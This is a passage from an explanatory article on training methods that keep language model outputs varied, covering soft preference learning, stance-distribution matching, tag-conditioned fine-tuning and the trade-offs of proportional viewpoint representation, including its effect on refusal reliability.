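Slocum and colleagues propose soft preference learning, which splits the usual penalty into two parts with separate weights:

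training score = reward + λ × entropy + β × average log-probability under the reference model

Ordinary RLHF and DPO are the special case where λ equals β. The solution changes to

new odds of A over B = (reference odds)^(β/λ) × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/λ)

If 80% of raters prefer A and the reference model makes A and B equally likely, the odds at λ = 1 are 1 × 4¹, or 4 to 1. The trained model then gives A 80% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. The table shows other values of λ, with β fixed at 0.1. Its last column is for two answers with equal rewards, one of which the reference model makes 1,000 times as likely as the other.

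| λ | Probability of the answer 80% prefer | Odds that start at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 99.9999% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 32 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 2 to 1 |

Separate weights avoid the stronger pull towards the reference model that a larger β brings, but a high λ has drawbacks, as the last column shows. It makes rare answers more common, and these may be original or just badly written, unless the reward model can tell the two apart. It also weakens the effect of the rewards. In the car example, setting λ to 1 raises the share of each strong answer from 0.002% to 18.5%, but off-task text, which had almost vanished, returns to 7.3%.

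The experiments show a similar trade-off. Slocum and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and compared soft preference learning with DPO at higher temperatures. Soft preference learning gave more variety for the same quality in all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. Quality eventually fell as λ rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, whereas at high temperatures it does. The best results came from values of λ between ordinary training and full proportionality. The researchers suggest this is partly because the ratings are noisy and some sharpening helps filter out the noise.

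In the maths experiments, λ was only 20% above β. By the formula, that would still turn an 80/20 preference into 99.999%, so these experiments barely test proportional representation. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models were less accurate when they had only one attempt. On the hardest school maths problems, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. On multiple-choice questions, raising λ slightly above β improved both calibration and accuracy.

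### Setting the share of each viewpoint

Soft preference learning makes every kind of answer more varied, including its wording and its mistakes. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose how often each viewpoint should appear, then maximise reward within that limit. Their method, stance-distribution matching, subtracts a second penalty from the usual training score:

κ × KL divergence of the model's viewpoint shares from the target shares

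Here κ is the weight of the new penalty. (They use its inverse.) In theory, the best solution leaves the answers within each viewpoint exactly as ordinary RLHF would, and changes only how often each viewpoint appears:

new share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−w) × (target share)^w, where w = κ / (β + κ)

Suppose a developer wants 20% strong yes, 60% balanced and 20% strong no on the car question. At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives each strong answer 0.002%. With the second penalty, each gets 0.2% if κ is also 0.1 and 10% if κ is 0.9, ignoring off-task text. The second penalty must therefore be much heavier than the first to bring the model close to its target. But as long as κ stays fixed, reducing β can't make a viewpoint in the target disappear, whereas in ordinary RLHF it would.

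The practical version uses two AI judges. One decides whether a prompt bears on the chosen value, such as individual choice versus obligations to a group, and the other places each answer on a scale between the two sides. The method compares the target with the mix of answers across all relevant prompts, which avoids having to draw many answers to each one. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so someone who repeated a question would get the same view every time. Dierking and colleagues think matching the overall mix is arguably a more natural aim than matching it on each prompt.

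The tests of this method cover only two settings, both with a Llama 3 8B model. In each, the model learned to favour the rewarded side of one value while its answers on a second value moved closer to their target. These results show that training can achieve both aims together, but they do not yet show how well the method works with many values at once.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues changed the training data. They had another model label passages of pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, place and characters, and put the tags before each passage, so their base models learned to write tags first and then matching text. During SFT, they also put tags before the example answers but left the tags out of the loss. The models learned how to answer a request with given tags, but still chose tags much as they had after pretraining. When a user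 asks for a story, such a model first draws tags at random, perhaps naming Baghdad as the setting, and then writes a story to fit them.

The table gives the average entropy of eight features of the stories.

| Story variety | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

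Tags prevented about 85% of the loss of variety in the largest model, and 73% and 56% in the smaller ones. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. Both halves of the method were necessary, because adding tags only during SFT, or leaving them out when the model wrote, gave much less variety.

These models are very small by current standards. The researchers tested only SFT, so later preference training might still narrow the choice of tags. A developer would have to label the pretraining data in advance. The method also preserves the web's mixture of subjects, which may not be the one anyone would choose.

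### How wide should the distribution be?

How varied a model's answers should be depends on the prompt. A question about Albert Einstein's birthday has one right answer, while a request for shop names has many. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers according to a numbered role in the prompt. The training rewards each role for answers unlike the other roles', but only if they pass a quality threshold. Without a role, the model answers normally. With roles, a trained version of Qwen3 8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original. The user or the software still has to decide when to use roles.

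When a model is unsure of a fact, giving the most likely answer every time and stating the confidence in words would be better than sampling from the model's probabilities. With sampling, a calibrated model that is 70% confident in an answer would give other answers 30% of the time, which would not help the person asking.

A model should always refuse to give dangerous content, and a high λ makes refusal less reliable. Suppose a refusal and a set of instructions for a weapon start out equally likely, and the refusal has a reward 2 points higher. At λ = 0.1 the model gives the instructions about twice in a billion attempts, but at λ = 1 it gives them 12% of the time. A developer who wants varied answers on some subjects therefore needs a method that doesn't affect others, such as stance-distribution matching, which applies its penalty only to relevant prompts. However, strictness makes models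 less useful for research. In *SimBench*, even the best models often predicted people's answers about conspiracy theories or manipulating others less accurately than an even split would.

Contested values are the hard case. Slocum and colleagues argue that a model should express views roughly in proportion to how many people hold them, because many people now get information from language models. In their income inequality example, a model that nearly always recommends the most popular policy could entrench that view at the expense of the others. But developers would have to choose which population the proportions should reflect. A model that matches its raters exactly represents only those raters, and it reproduces their mistakes as well as their opinions.

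Dierking and colleagues think a narrow default can be appropriate when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat to a stranger, but should switch to vegan recipes once the stranger mentions being vegan. This requires a model that can still take up other views, and heavy one-sided training can damage that ability.

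Proportional representation makes most sense when someone uses many answers together, as in a simulated survey, a search for ideas or repeated attempts at a hard problem, and less sense when one person asks one question. If public opinion splits 80 to 20 and a model takes sides in that proportion, a fifth of users might get the minority's answer with no sign that most others got a different one. A single answer that sets out the main views and how common they are would tell each user more.
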